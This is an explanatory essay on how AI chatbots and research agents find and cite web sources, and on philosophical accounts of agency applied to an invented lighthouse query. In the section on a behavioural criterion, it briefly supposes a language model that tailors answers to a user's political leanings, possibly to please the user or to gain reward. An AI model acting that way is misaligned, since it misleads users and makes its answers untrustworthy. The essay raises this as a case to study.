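# Whether current AI systems seek information purposefully and verify their sources

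## How chatbots and research agents come by their sources

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini can search the web while they compose an answer, and they link to pages they found. Since late 2024, Google and OpenAI have also offered slower products called "deep research", which work for minutes on one request and return a long report with citations. Sometimes a system finds a good source roughly as a careful person would, by searching, reading several pages and rejecting the unreliable ones. But it can also cite a good source because a search engine ranked it first or because an administrator had blocked the bad ones. The finished answer looks the same either way, so judging whether these systems search purposefully and check what they find requires looking at how they produced the answer.

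### The working parts

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible word or word fragment is to come next. Software picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, building the answer piece by piece. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, a very large set of numbers. Developers set these through training, in which they run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust the numbers until its predictions improve. The parameters end up holding a good deal of factual information, but not as documents with authors and dates, so when a model produces somebody's birthday from its parameters, there is no source document to cite.

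On its own, a language model can only emit text. It reaches the web through a tool call, which is text in an agreed format that gives, for example, the name of a search tool and a query. Outside software detects the call, sends the query to a search engine and adds the results to the model's input, where they affect every later prediction. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, call this software the harness. A model has to learn the format first. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) describe an early browsing system they built at OpenAI. They collected about 6,000 demonstrations of people answering questions through a text-only browser, because a model trained on ordinary prose would not have learned which commands were valid.

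Retrieval means fetching text from an index or the web into the model's input, regardless of what triggers it. For example, the model may make a tool call, or code may run a search on every incoming question, whether or not the model would have searched.

The harness can also go round more than once. Results come back, and the model either issues another call or writes its answer. A language model run in such a loop, so that it plans, searches, reads and writes an answer or report, is a research agent; the "deep research" products are one kind. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, put the loop into the usual notation for agents. At step *t* the model has a context

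c_t = (o_1, a_1, …, o_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_t),

which is everything it has observed (o) and done (a) so far, and a policy π(a_t | c_t) that gives the probability of each next action in that context. To the ordinary actions, such as searching Wikipedia, they added "thoughts". A thought is text that triggers nothing outside the model, so no observation comes back. It does join the context, c_{t+1} = (c_t, a_t), and so bears on whatever follows. If the model writes that a paragraph lacks the date it needs, that sentence is now part of the input from which the next query comes.

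A trace records the queries an agent made during a run, the pages it opened, the text returned and any visible reasoning. Most of the evidence on how agents behave comes from traces, but those from commercial systems have gaps. The sample trace in Google's developer guide to search with Gemini includes a summary of the model's reasoning, the query and the cited answer, but its search results step contains only the code for displaying search suggestions. According to the documentation for Anthropic's *Web search tool*, each result includes the page's address, title and age, with the page's content encrypted, so developers can see which pages came back but cannot read everything the model received.

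### Three routes to an answer

A model can answer from its parameters, which store what it remembers of its training data, without consulting any source. Yao and colleagues compared this with searching with the ReAct loop, using Google's PaLM-540B. On HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from two or more Wikipedia passages, step-by-step reasoning from memory got 29.4% exactly right and the ReAct loop got 27.4%. On FEVER, where the task is to say whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or leaves it open, the ReAct loop scored 60.9% and reasoning from memory scored 56.3%.

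The failures differed more than the scores. The researchers read 200 of the HotpotQA runs by hand, half of them failures. Of the failed runs from memory, 56% contained invented facts or reasoning, while none of the failed loop runs did. Of the loop's failures, 23% came from searches that found nothing useful and 47% from reasoning errors, which included repeating the same step. PaLM and these percentages are long obsolete, but the contrast is still a fair picture of the benefits and drawbacks of search.

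The next route is a single automatic retrieval. Code takes the user's question, finds the passages most like it and puts them in the model's input before the model has generated a word. In the common version, an embedding function turns each text into a list of numbers, a vector, and the system ranks passages by the rule that Nakano and colleagues give for this family of methods:

p(passage | query) ∝ exp(embed(passage) · embed(query)).

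The dot product on the right grows as the two vectors line up. If one passage scores 5 and another 3, the first gets e², or about 7.4, times the weight of the second. The rule measures only similarity to the question, so a confidently stated falsehood on the same topic can score as high as a true statement.

Simple code can also determine whether a system searches at all. An earlier version of Gemini's search feature gave each prompt a prediction score and, by Google's account, grounded the answer in search results when the score reached a threshold. According to The Decoder's *Google adds search to Gemini API with premium pricing*, the default threshold was 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and developers could change it. With the threshold at zero, every prompt led to a search.

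In a loop, the model writes each query. WebGPT, for example, could send a query to Microsoft's Bing, follow a link, find a phrase on a page, scroll, go back, quote a passage or end the session. Browsing stopped when the model ended the session, used up its actions (100 in the main evaluations) or had quoted the maximum amount of text. The model then wrote its answer from the question and the quoted passages.

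A single answer can mix these routes. Anthropic's documentation includes a sample response to a question about the birth of the mathematician Claude Shannon. The response gives the date and the town (Petoskey, Michigan) and cites Wikipedia. The quoted extract includes the date but ends before any mention of the town. The town may well appear further down the same page, or the model may have produced it from its parameters, and a reader can't tell which from the response.

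Yao and colleagues combined answering from memory with searching. In one arrangement, they sampled up to 21 answers from memory and turned to search if the most common answer made up less than half of them. With 21 samples, this raised the FEVER score to 64.6%. The researchers chose how much inconsistency would trigger a search, and the model only supplied the answers, although they describe the arrangement as letting the model decide when to switch.

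### One question, step by step

Here is an invented run, about an invented lighthouse, of the kind a chatbot with a search tool might produce.

| Step | What happens | Who settled it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A user types "How tall is the Carrow Point lighthouse?" and leaves the search setting on automatic. | The user wrote the question. The product's designers made "automatic" the default. |
| 2 | The model emits a tool call with the query "Carrow Point lighthouse height". | The model, both in searching at all and in the wording. |
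| 3 | Ten results come back, with a tourist board's page at the top. | The search engine's ranking set the order. The designers picked the engine and the number of results. |
| 4 | The model opens the top result, which puts the light 41 metres above the sea. Its visible reasoning notes that this is not the height of the tower. | The model picked the link. The ranking made it the obvious one to pick. |
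| 5 | The model emits a second query, "Carrow Point lighthouse tower height metres". The national lighthouse authority's page comes first and lists a tower of 24 metres. | The model worded the query. The ranking put the authority on top. |
| 6 | The model writes "24 metres" with a link to the authority's page, and makes no further calls. | The model stopped. The designers had capped the number of searches and built in the links. |

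Here, "the model" decided something only in the sense that the words came from its output and not from the user or fixed code. The designers also influenced those entries, since the training and instructions they give a model affect how readily it searches and when it stops.

In step 5, the system seems to have registered what was missing. It is harder to say what deserves credit for the quality of the source. The new query helped to bring up the authority's page, the ranking put it first, and the trace shows no sign that the model favoured the page because it was the authority's. If a hobbyist's page with a misprint (42 metres instead of 24) had ranked first, the same six steps might have led to a wrong answer that was just as neatly linked to a source.

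### From WebGPT to the current defaults

WebGPT, a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3, appeared in December 2021. Human judges preferred its answers to those of its human demonstrators 56% of the time. ReAct followed in October 2022 and required no further training. Six worked examples in the prompt for HotpotQA, and three for FEVER, were enough to get an unmodified model to follow the search loop. Google launched a research agent called Deep Research in Gemini on 11 December 2024 (Android Authority, 2024). Google's *Try Deep Research and our new experimental model in Gemini* describes a research plan that the user revises or approves before the system starts work. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) announced a rival in February 2025, which took 5 to 30 minutes per request and was trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful runs. OpenAI conceded at launch that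 the product might struggle to tell authoritative information from rumour. A year later it let users restrict searches to sites they trust, which leaves part of that judgment to the user.

Ordinary chatbots now search on their own initiative in the thin sense above. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, the chatbot may search automatically when a question would benefit from current information, and users can also select search manually. ChatGPT typically rewrites the question into one or more queries and may send narrower ones after the first results. In OpenAI's example, a researcher asks about cancer drugs that target a protein called CCR8. ChatGPT first searches for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and later for "CHS-114 conference 2025", which names a particular compound. The user's location and saved memories can also shape a query, so when a vegan in San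 Francisco asks for nearby restaurants, ChatGPT may search for vegan restaurants in San Francisco.

Anthropic describes a similar division for developers who build on Claude. When the developer supplies a search tool, Claude searches for recent events, current prices and other things likely to have changed, and answers from memory on established facts, mathematics and basic science. A question about a single fact typically takes one to three searches, and a comparison can take ten or more. Developers can instruct the model to search more or less readily, cap the number of searches, and allow or block particular websites. Newer versions of Claude also write code that filters the results before they enter the model's input, so its output helps determine what it reads as well as what it searches for.

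Under Google's current guide for Gemini, the model likewise writes the queries and decides whether a search would improve the answer, a decision that used to depend on the 0.3 threshold. Google's search page can, however, show an AI answer that the user didn't ask for. Google's *AI features and your website* explains that AI Overviews, the generated summaries above the ordinary links, appear only when Google's systems determine that they add something, and that one query may lead to several related searches.

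Other people make some of the choices about sources before the user asks a question. Administrators can switch off ChatGPT's search for a whole organisation. In some workplaces, the chatbot searches pages that OpenAI has already indexed and stored instead of the live web, according to OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces*.

All of this comes from the companies' own documentation, which describes how the products should behave, not how they have been measured to behave. OpenAI advises users to open a cited source, see whether it supports the answer and look at its date. Neither OpenAI's page nor the Anthropic and Google developer guides list a step in which the system checks one source against another before it answers. The models may do so anyway, but the documentation doesn't show whether they do.

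Nakano and colleagues tested WebGPT on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, GPT-3 on its own, under one of two prompts, predicted seven years of bad luck, while WebGPT answered that you might cut yourself. The researchers believed WebGPT did better because it had an incentive to prefer reliable sources. They attributed this incentive to Bing's filtering and to their own instructions, which told the people who supplied and judged the training answers to value trustworthy references. WebGPT still sometimes quoted highly unreliable pages, and it told one questioner that wishes can come true by the power of thought. Its citations depended on the search engine and the instructions as well as the model, so it is unclear how much of the searching or checking, if any, was the system's own.

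## What it means for an AI system to act for a goal

More facts about WebGPT would only partly settle how much of its searching was its own, because people also disagree about what it takes for a machine to search *for* something rather than run a procedure that happens to turn something up. This is a disagreement about agency, roughly the capacity to act for a goal.

AI researchers use the word "agent" freely. Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, a report on a symposium about philosophy and AI, notes that they often do so without supposing any subjectivity or moral responsibility, and sees a real tension between this usage and what philosophers mean. Philosophers don't agree among themselves either. Their accounts are easiest to compare on particular cases, and these four will do:

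- A thermostat turns a boiler on when a room is cold and off when it is warm.
- A chess engine works through possible moves and replies and plays the move that comes out best.
- A chatbot answers "How tall is the Carrow Point lighthouse?" (the invented one from the earlier example) from its parameters, without searching.
- A research agent gets the same question and tries to open the lighthouse authority's page. The page no longer exists, so the agent gets an error message and looks for the authority's printed list of lights instead.

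### Goals as a way of predicting behaviour

A simple test of whether a system has goals is whether assuming that it does helps predict its behaviour. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. The physical stance relies on its material make-up and the laws of physics. The design stance assumes that it will do what it was built to do, which is how we can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The intentional stance treats it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose, then predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Dennett claims that to have beliefs and desires is just to be a system whose behaviour can be predicted reliably and extensively from the intentional stance.

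Dennett himself raised the objection that the method works on everything, using the lectern in his lecture room as an example. If the lectern believes that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there, it should stay put, and it does. He answered that we already knew what the lectern would do and had tailored the beliefs and desires to fit. With a chess computer, though, the method yields new predictions. Most positions allow many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen are worth considering, so an opponent who assumes that the machine wants to win can rule out most of the options without knowing anything about its circuits. Dennett also insisted that this success is objective. Observers can choose whether to take up the stance, but how well it then predicts doesn't depend on them.

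Dennett also counted the thermostat as a system with beliefs, though a degenerate case with perhaps half a dozen of them. Treating the research agent this way is more useful. If we assume that it wants the height of the tower and has registered that the page is gone, we can predict that it will look for the height elsewhere, though not the exact words of its next query. The chatbot answering from memory is a harder case. We can predict the topic and form of its answer by assuming either that it wants to tell the truth about the lighthouse or that it wants to produce something that sounds right. A single reply gives us little basis for choosing between these assumptions.

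### Goals that come from learning

Dennett's test depends only on behaviour. Fred Dretske, another philosopher of mind, held that behaviour is action only if thought governs it. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) describes his theory as having three conditions: the system must have internal states that correlate with some feature of its surroundings, it must learn to produce the output when it is in those states, and it must learn this partly because of the correlation. For example, a bird tries red pellets, finds them tasty and learns to peck whenever its visual system is in the state that correlates with red pellets. That state now causes the pecking because it indicates red pellets. A thermostat also has a state that correlates with cold and switches on the boiler, but the thermostat didn't learn this connection, engineers built it in, so for Dretske it doesn't act.

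Butlin thinks Dretske's conditions are still too permissive. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, meets all of them, because it learned to label pictures in such a way that the pattern of activity that goes with pandas came to cause the label "panda" because of that correlation. Yet it isn't trying to achieve anything. Butlin argues that AlexNet's labels don't affect which picture it sees next, so it can't learn to produce an output for the sake of what the output makes possible. He therefore also requires that the learning be sensitive to this instrumental value.

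Reinforcement learning has that sensitivity. In a version called Q-learning, the system keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward to expect after taking action *a* in state *s*. After each step, it moves the estimate in the direction of

R + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where R is the reward it has just received, Q(s′, a′) is its estimate for the best action in the new state, and γ is a factor that discounts later rewards. Take an invented system that can run a search, which earns nothing, and then open a page, which earns 10. All estimates start at zero, γ is 0.9, and the system adjusts each estimate by half the value of the formula. On the first run, the search gets 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 and stays at zero. Opening the page gets 10 + 0 − 0 = 10, so that estimate rises to 5. On the second run, the search gets 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, and its estimate rises to 2.25. The search itself has still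 earned nothing, but the system has begun to favour it because of where it leads.

On Butlin's view, two systems can behave alike even though only one is an agent. A chess program that looks ahead using rules and values supplied by its programmers is not an agent, because it has learned nothing. A program that learned to play through reinforcement learning is an agent, and it remains one after its developers stop the training, because its moves still result from that training. Butlin also imagines a system that learns from examples to copy a reinforcement learner's choices. He denies that the copy is an agent, even if it behaves identically, because its own training was not sensitive to the consequences of its choices.

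Some language models appear to meet this standard, and others don't. While a model trains on next-word prediction, its guesses don't affect the text it sees next, so Butlin concludes that a model with no other training is not an agent, however purposeful its writing seems. By his standard, the searches that an unmodified model ran under ReAct were not actions. OpenAI, by contrast, trained its deep research system by rewarding successful runs, in which each query affects what comes back, so that system appears to have the kind of training history that agency requires.

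The chatbot answering from memory is a borderline case if its developers also used reinforcement learning, as they now usually do. If each word counts as an output, earlier words affect later inputs, and the reward applies to the whole sequence. But if the entire answer counts as one output, training resembles a bandit problem, in which a system learns which of several levers gives the most reward while the situation never changes. Butlin excludes systems that only solve problems of this kind. I would not rely much on either way of counting, and I don't think anyone judging a commercial product should either, because outsiders seldom know enough about its training to apply the test.

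### Agency in degrees

*Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a working paper from the University of Michigan, advises against looking for a canonical definition and suggests treating agency as having several dimensions, which may be more or less developed. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, works out a scheme of this kind with five:

- Goal-directedness: there are states that the system aims for in many kinds of situation and tries to keep up in the face of disturbance.
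- Autonomy: it starts its own activity and relies on what it has learned more than on what its designers built in.
- Efficacy: it affects the world without a person in between.
- Planning: it makes decisions that depend on one another over a long stretch of time.
- Intentionality: it acts for reasons, which for Dung includes being able to reflect on them and to endorse or reject them.

He treats goal-directedness as basic to agency, so a system with none is not an agent. For the minimal form, he adopts Dennett's standard that a system has a goal if describing it that way helps us understand what it does. A chess engine qualifies because it helps to think of it as trying to capture the queen. A pocket calculator doesn't, because saying that it wants to get its sums right explains nothing further. A thermostat is an intermediate case, since it holds a temperature against disturbance, but anyone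 who knows its design gains little by describing it in terms of goals.

In a more demanding sense, a system acts for a goal when it represents how valuable an outcome is and which actions lead to it, and chooses its actions on that basis. A system acting from habit has learned only that certain actions tend to be rewarded. Psychologists distinguish the two in animals by devaluing the outcome. They teach a rat to press a lever for food, make that food unappealing to it, and then see whether it still presses. A rat that was pressing to get the food stops, while one that was pressing out of habit continues for a while.

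Dung rates language models without tools low on two dimensions. ChatGPT does nothing until somebody prompts it, so it lacks autonomy, and a model that only produces text lacks efficacy. A search tool helps somewhat, since a research agent can send queries and open pages without a person in between, but the agent still waits for a question and its findings still affect the world mostly through its readers. Under Dung's rule, one system has more agency than another overall only if it scores at least as high on all five dimensions and higher on some. By that rule, the research agent plausibly has more agency than the chatbot. The rule may not rank the research agent against a strong game-playing system, because the game-playing system may plan further ahead while the research agent has more effect on the world.

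### Agency as adapting to consequences

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy, their rule for choosing actions, if their actions influenced the world in a different way. This separates agents from things that are optimal by accident, such as a rock of exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock isn't trying to reduce the flow of water, and it would stay as it is if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit fits the definition because it would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

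Their worked example is a mouse on a row of three squares. It starts in the middle and chooses left or right. The floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

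and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. Now the experimenter moves the cheese, so that it is on the right with probability only 0.1. The two figures change places. A mouse that has had the opportunity to learn about the move will go left, and a clockwork mouse that always turns right will not.

The same method can separate ends from means. If the experimenter changes how slippery the ice is, the mouse adapts to this as well. But if the experimenter then makes the mouse's position irrelevant to whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops responding to the ice, which shows that it cared about position only as a way to get the cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that, under assumptions including that agents always choose optimally, such interventions identify which parts of a system are decisions and which outcomes those decisions serve.

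Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, a thermostat is not an agent, because if somebody swapped its heater for a cooler, it would still switch the cooler on in the cold. The thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, because its designers would have built it differently had they known about the swap. Kenton and colleagues treat most trained reinforcement learning systems in the same way, since the training process adapts to changed consequences but the finished policy is frozen and generally does not. Butlin disagrees and considers the frozen system an agent too.

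Language models complicate this, because a model with fixed parameters can still receive new information about its situation in its input. Kenton and colleagues remark that it is easy to inform people of a change in what their actions will bring about, because we can tell them in words. We can do the same with a language model. Strictly speaking, its policy π(a | c) has not changed when it acts differently in a new context, because the same rule has received a different input. But if we take the parameters as given and look at what the system does over a run, the research agent's detour is an adaptation, because the agent stops relying on the link after an error message shows that opening it no longer leads to the tower's height. The chatbot answering from memory has less room to adapt, though we could, for example, tell it that its reader will misread metres as feet and see whether it changes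 how it writes the answer. A chess engine adapts only if it can take in new rules instead of having them fixed in its code.

### Agency as self-maintenance

Some philosophers and cognitive scientists define agency in a way that no present AI system can satisfy. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) start from embodied theories of mind, on which an agent must produce and sustain itself through its own activity, initiate its interactions with its surroundings, and generate the norms by which those interactions go well or badly. A bacterium that swims away from poison does this in a small way, because its continued existence depends on what it does. They argue that a language model is not the product of its own activity and does not generate its own goals. They describe ChatGPT as something like a talking library that can take part in purposeful tasks without having a purpose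 of its own.

The self-maintenance test captures something that the other accounts leave out, which is that nothing goes badly for the research agent if it reports the wrong height. It is less clear whether that disqualifies the agent from having a goal at all. *Agency from a causal perspective*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, accepts that an agent that doesn't persist can't coherently pursue a goal, but it also describes satellite navigation systems as somewhat goal-directed, although they have no drive to preserve themselves. Dung objects that any account that excludes artificial agents from the start can't describe how artificial systems differ from each other. That objection applies here, because all four cases fail the self-maintenance test equally.

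The table applies each account to the four cases. Where an author did not discuss a case, the verdict extends the account to it.

| Account | Thermostat | Chess engine | Chatbot answering from memory | Research agent that changes route |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intentional stance | Barely | Yes | Yes, but which goal is unclear | Yes |
| Learning sensitive to instrumental value | No | Only if it learned to play by reinforcement learning or similar | Not after next-word training alone; otherwise disputable | Yes if trained on rewarded runs; no if only prompted |
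| Five dimensions | Borderline | Minimal goal-directedness | Minimal goal-directedness; little autonomy or efficacy | Higher on efficacy and planning; still waits for a prompt |
| Adapting to consequences | No, except together with its designers | Only if it can take in changed rules | To a limited extent | Yes within a run, if its context counts |
| Self-maintenance | No | No | No | No |

### Must the goal be the system's own?

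Someone can grant that the research agent changes route in a useful way and still deny that it seeks anything. The argument runs as follows:

1. To seek information intentionally, a system must have goals of its own.
2. Current AI systems have no goals of their own. Prompts and training set their goals, or they merely play the part of someone who has goals.
3. So current AI systems do not seek information intentionally.

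The conclusion follows if "own" means the same thing in both premises, but the example of a reference librarian casts doubt on the first. A reader asks her for the height of a lighthouse, which doesn't interest her. She looks in one directory, finds the page torn out and tries another. She is plainly searching on purpose, although the reader chose what she should search for. So a goal doesn't have to originate with the searcher.

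The librarian's second step is aimed at finding the lighthouse's height because she chose it in response to the first step's failure to supply it. That would be true even if she hated the job. A sceptic will reply that she has made the goal her own, since she took the job for reasons that matter to her, could refuse the request, and will answer for a wrong result. This is true, and most of it is missing in the research agent, but it explains why she took on the task, not why her second step serves the goal. Dung's scheme allows for this distinction. He connects having goals of one's own with real independence from outside control, and acting for reasons with being able to reflect on them, and he counts both separately from minimal goal-directedness. In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, van Lier would reserve the word "agent" for systems that things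 can be "up to". In the lighthouse example, the wording of the second query is in some sense up to the research agent, but whether to take on the question is not.

Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, defend a version of the first half of the second premise. They argue that current systems work within rigid boundaries of pre-programmed objectives and so don't show true goal-directed behaviour. If the complaint is about where the objectives come from, it would also rule out goal-directed behaviour in people, since evolution gave them hunger and upbringing gave them many of their other wants. Butlin even holds that a history of learning or selection is what gives a system goals. If the complaint is about rigidity, it is a fair empirical claim. A system that tried the same dead link ten times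 would support it, while one that finds the printed list is evidence against it, at least for that task, and no programmer had to write down "find the height of Carrow Point" in advance.

In *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Murray Shanahan and two colleagues proposed that a chatbot is best understood as playing a character, because the underlying model has learned to continue human writing. Their example is the game of twenty questions, in which a person thinks of an object and keeps it in mind throughout. If a user regenerates a chatbot's final answer several times, it may name a different object each time, all consistent with its earlier replies, because it never had one object in mind. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that writes "I want to find a reliable figure" may be producing what a researcher in its position would probably write.

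The role-play view is a good reason not to accept a system's statements about its aims as evidence that it has them, but a weaker reason to deny that a tool-using system searches. An actor playing a man looking for his keys doesn't need to find them, and he can look in the same drawer every night. A research agent that "plays" a researcher sends real queries, gets real results, and has to deal with whatever comes back, including unexpected errors. If its behavior still serves the goal under those conditions, calling it a performance doesn't change what we should expect it to do there. The role-play view does imply a different prediction about where systems fail. A system that only imitates should do well where its training text shows what researchers do, and badly where the goal requires something researchers rarely write down. Reinforcement learning on completed tasks also weakens the role-play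 view, since it rewards results as well as resemblance to human text.

The argument depends on a shift in the meaning of "own". If a system's own goal is one it originated, endorsed or has a stake in, the second premise is largely true of today's research agents. But the librarian shows that searching on purpose doesn't require originating the goal, and it is doubtful that it requires endorsing the goal or having a stake in it. If a system's own goal is only one that steers what it does, the first premise is plausible, but the second may be false. A philosopher who reserves "intentional" for the richer sense can still accept the conclusion, but that doesn't settle whether the behaviour is goal-directed.

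### Belief, understanding and consciousness

Even a borrowed goal seems to require beliefs. The research agent's detour makes sense only if something in it registers that the page is missing. How much more belief requires is in dispute. Dung adopts conditions that the philosophers Albert Newen and Tobias Starzak devised for animals. The system's informational states must be separable from its motivations and able to combine with various other motivations. They must also have some internal structure, such as parts that stand for objects and properties, and the system must be able to revise them when new evidence arrives. The agent's response to the error message seems to meet some of these conditions, because it can use the same fact to choose its next query and to warn the reader that the official page has gone. But good behaviour alone doesn't show whether the model's internal states have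 the right structure.

Dennett argues that a system's understanding grows with the number and variety of its links to the world. His simple thermostat has no concept of heat, since the same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were attached to different devices. He then imagines adding an eye that can pick out shivering people, an ear, some knowledge of geography and the ability to shop around for fuel. With each addition, it becomes harder to find another job the machine could do unchanged, and more natural to say that its states are about heat and about this room. A research agent has many links, since it can look up the lighthouse in a directory, a photograph's caption or a ship's log. But nearly all of them run through text and images that other people made, and it can't measure the tower itself. How far this limits its understanding is still contested.

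Consciousness is the easiest of the three to set aside here. Dung defines all five of his dimensions of agency without it, for two reasons. Consciousness is notoriously hard to investigate, so requiring it would make agency just as hard to establish, and a separate concept of agency can explain differences that consciousness doesn't. He admits that it is controversial whether acting on reasons is independent of consciousness, and that it is an open question whether a being could have every form of agency in full without any experience. These doubts matter little for the minimal case, since hardly anyone thinks a chess engine must feel something to be trying to win in Dennett's sense.

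In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, a paper from Google, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) take a similar view of systems that deal in knowledge. They start from the textbook idea that an agent acts on its environment to achieve goals, based on its beliefs about that environment. They then distinguish a narrow kind of epistemic agency, questioning and revising one's own beliefs, from a broad kind, which includes changing what other people know or how they weigh evidence. They base their definition on the broad kind because it is disputed whether AI systems have justified beliefs. They define an epistemic AI agent as an entity that can pursue epistemic goals autonomously, without sustained human input, and that actively shapes its epistemic environment. Epistemic goals, such as acquiring information and avoiding error, concern knowledge, understanding and truth.

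The definition suits Marchal and colleagues' concern with how such systems affect what societies know, but it is less useful for deciding whether a given system seeks anything. A chatbot that answers millions of people from memory shapes the epistemic environment whether or not it pursues knowledge, so a system can meet the second clause without meeting the first. The first clause is also hard to apply because the definition includes no test for "pursuing". Marchal and colleagues also point to the view that a system's outputs can be justified if it reliably tracks the truth, even without understanding or intention. But a system can be reliable because an administrator has blocked every bad website, and then the administrator deserves the credit for avoiding error.

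### A behavioural criterion

The accounts differ over history, inner structure and what is at stake for the system, but most of them consider how behaviour changes with circumstances. Dennett's predictions have to hold when circumstances change, Dung's minimal goal-directedness requires the same robustness, and Kenton and colleagues use counterfactual adaptation as a test for goal-directed influence. The working criterion from here on is therefore whether the behaviour still serves the end when circumstances are changed.

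In symbols, let V(b, c) be how well behaviour *b* serves a given end in circumstances *c*. A system shows behaviour b₁ in circumstances c₁. The experimenter then brings about circumstances c₂, in which b₁ would serve the end badly, and lets the system find out. If the system now shows behaviour b₂, the trial counts in favour of goal-directedness when

V(b₂, c₂) > V(b₁, c₂).

For the mouse after the cheese has moved, the left side is 0.70 and the right side is 0.30. For the research agent, b₁ is opening the authority's page, and b₂ is going to the printed list.

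A single trial proves little, because the system may have changed its behaviour appropriately by luck. The test needs several changes that should affect the system's behaviour and some that should not. A system looking for the tower's height has no reason to search again if only the colour of the authority's page has changed. It should also stop searching when that no longer serves the goal, for instance when the user has supplied an authenticated copy of the builder's plans.

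The experimenter also has to work out which goal the behaviour serves. Suppose that the agent really tends to produce any answer with a respectable-looking link. When the authority's page works, this leads to the same 24 metres as a search for the truth would. When the page is gone, the tourist board's page still offers a number and a link, but its 41 metres is the height of the light above the sea, so it would satisfy this tendency but not a search for the truth. *Agency from a causal perspective* gives a similar case, a language model that adapts its answers to the user's political leanings. Because it adapts, the model may well have a goal, but that goal might be to please the user or to get more reward. Later experiments that measure goal-directedness in current agents have to rule out alternative goals like these.

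Meeting the criterion doesn't show that a system has a stake in the goal, understands it or experiences anything in pursuing it. Butlin's copy also meets the criterion, though it behaves like an agent without having learned from consequences, so anyone who shares Butlin's view will also want to know how a system was trained. Nor does meeting the criterion show which part of a product is responsible for the behavior. If a programmer wrote a rule into the harness that sends a second query whenever a page fails to load, the product as a whole adapts although the model contributed nothing. This explanation is less plausible when the product adapts in ways that no programmer is likely to have foreseen, and the trace can sometimes rule it out.

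Failure is ambiguous as well. An agent that stops at the missing page may have no goal beyond reaching that page. It may also have run out of searches, not know that the printed list exists, or have received an empty result where a person would have seen an error message. Kenton and colleagues account for the last possibility by requiring that the system be able to respond to the change. An experimenter who skips that step can wrongly conclude that a system has no goal when it only lacked information.

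## What separates purposeful search from retrieval on cue

A system searches purposefully when its queries and its stopping point depend on what it still lacks for its question. In retrieval on cue, something such as an incoming prompt, or the word "latest" in it, sets off a search that runs the same way whatever the system already has. Purposeful search has three marks:

1. It begins from a gap. The system searches because it lacks something its question requires, and it would not search if it already had it.
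2. Each query depends on what earlier queries returned.
3. It stops once it has settled the question, or once further search is not worth the cost.

Each mark concerns what the system would do if things were different, so one trace can't establish any of them. In the Carrow Point run, the agent read a page that gave only the height of the light above the sea, then sent a query containing the words "tower height". The query looks like a response to the page, but a system that always sends such a query second would produce the same trace. To tell the two apart, we would have to put the tower's height on the first page and see whether the agent still sends the second query.

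### Having a question open

In *Zetetic Epistemology*, the philosopher Jane Friedman (2020) describes three moments in a typical inquiry: someone begins to wonder about a question, starts working on it, and settles it. In her example, she walks along a waterfront and wonders why so many boats are called S.S. something, but she is busy with her walk and lets it go. A week later she wins a boat, has to name it, and searches online for what the letters mean. She learns that they stand for "steam screw", a kind of steamship, and decides against using them because her boat is a canoe. She investigated the question only when she needed the answer.

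According to Friedman, a person has a question open when they are curious about it, wonder about it or have some similar attitude towards it, which involves suspending judgment about the answer. People can understand a question without having it open, since they understand plenty of questions whose answers they already know. She also argues that nobody should have a question open while knowing its answer.

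The first mark depends on whether an agent acts as if the question is unsettled, looking for an answer while it lacks one and not when it already has one. The agent doesn't have to wonder about the question, and it's doubtful that a language model wonders about anything. Friedman herself separates searching from curiosity. She says that if her mother really wants her to look for evidence on some matter, that may give her a reason to look, but it isn't clear that it gives her a reason to be curious. A research agent is in much the same position, since the user supplies the question.

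Friedman also contrasts learning by accident with learning by design. People hear thunder or smell coffee without trying to, but to find out whether a colleague is at work, they knock on her door. When code runs a search before the model generates any text, the model does nothing to get the passages, much as a listener does nothing to hear thunder. The passages may still be exactly what the question requires.

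In Friedman's sense, an inquirer can settle a question by coming to believe a false answer. An agent may therefore have searched purposefully even if it stops after reading 42 metres on a hobbyist's page when the true figure is 24. Whether it should have doubted the page is a separate question. *Epistemic Alignment* (Clark, Shen and colleagues, 2025) lists five tasks in good inquiry, borrowed from the philosophers de Ridder and Hookway: posing good questions, choosing strategies, recognising when one has an answer, assessing the quality of evidence, and judging when one has covered the relevant lines of investigation. The three marks concern strategy and the two judgments about when to stop. They leave out the quality of evidence, which is part of checking.

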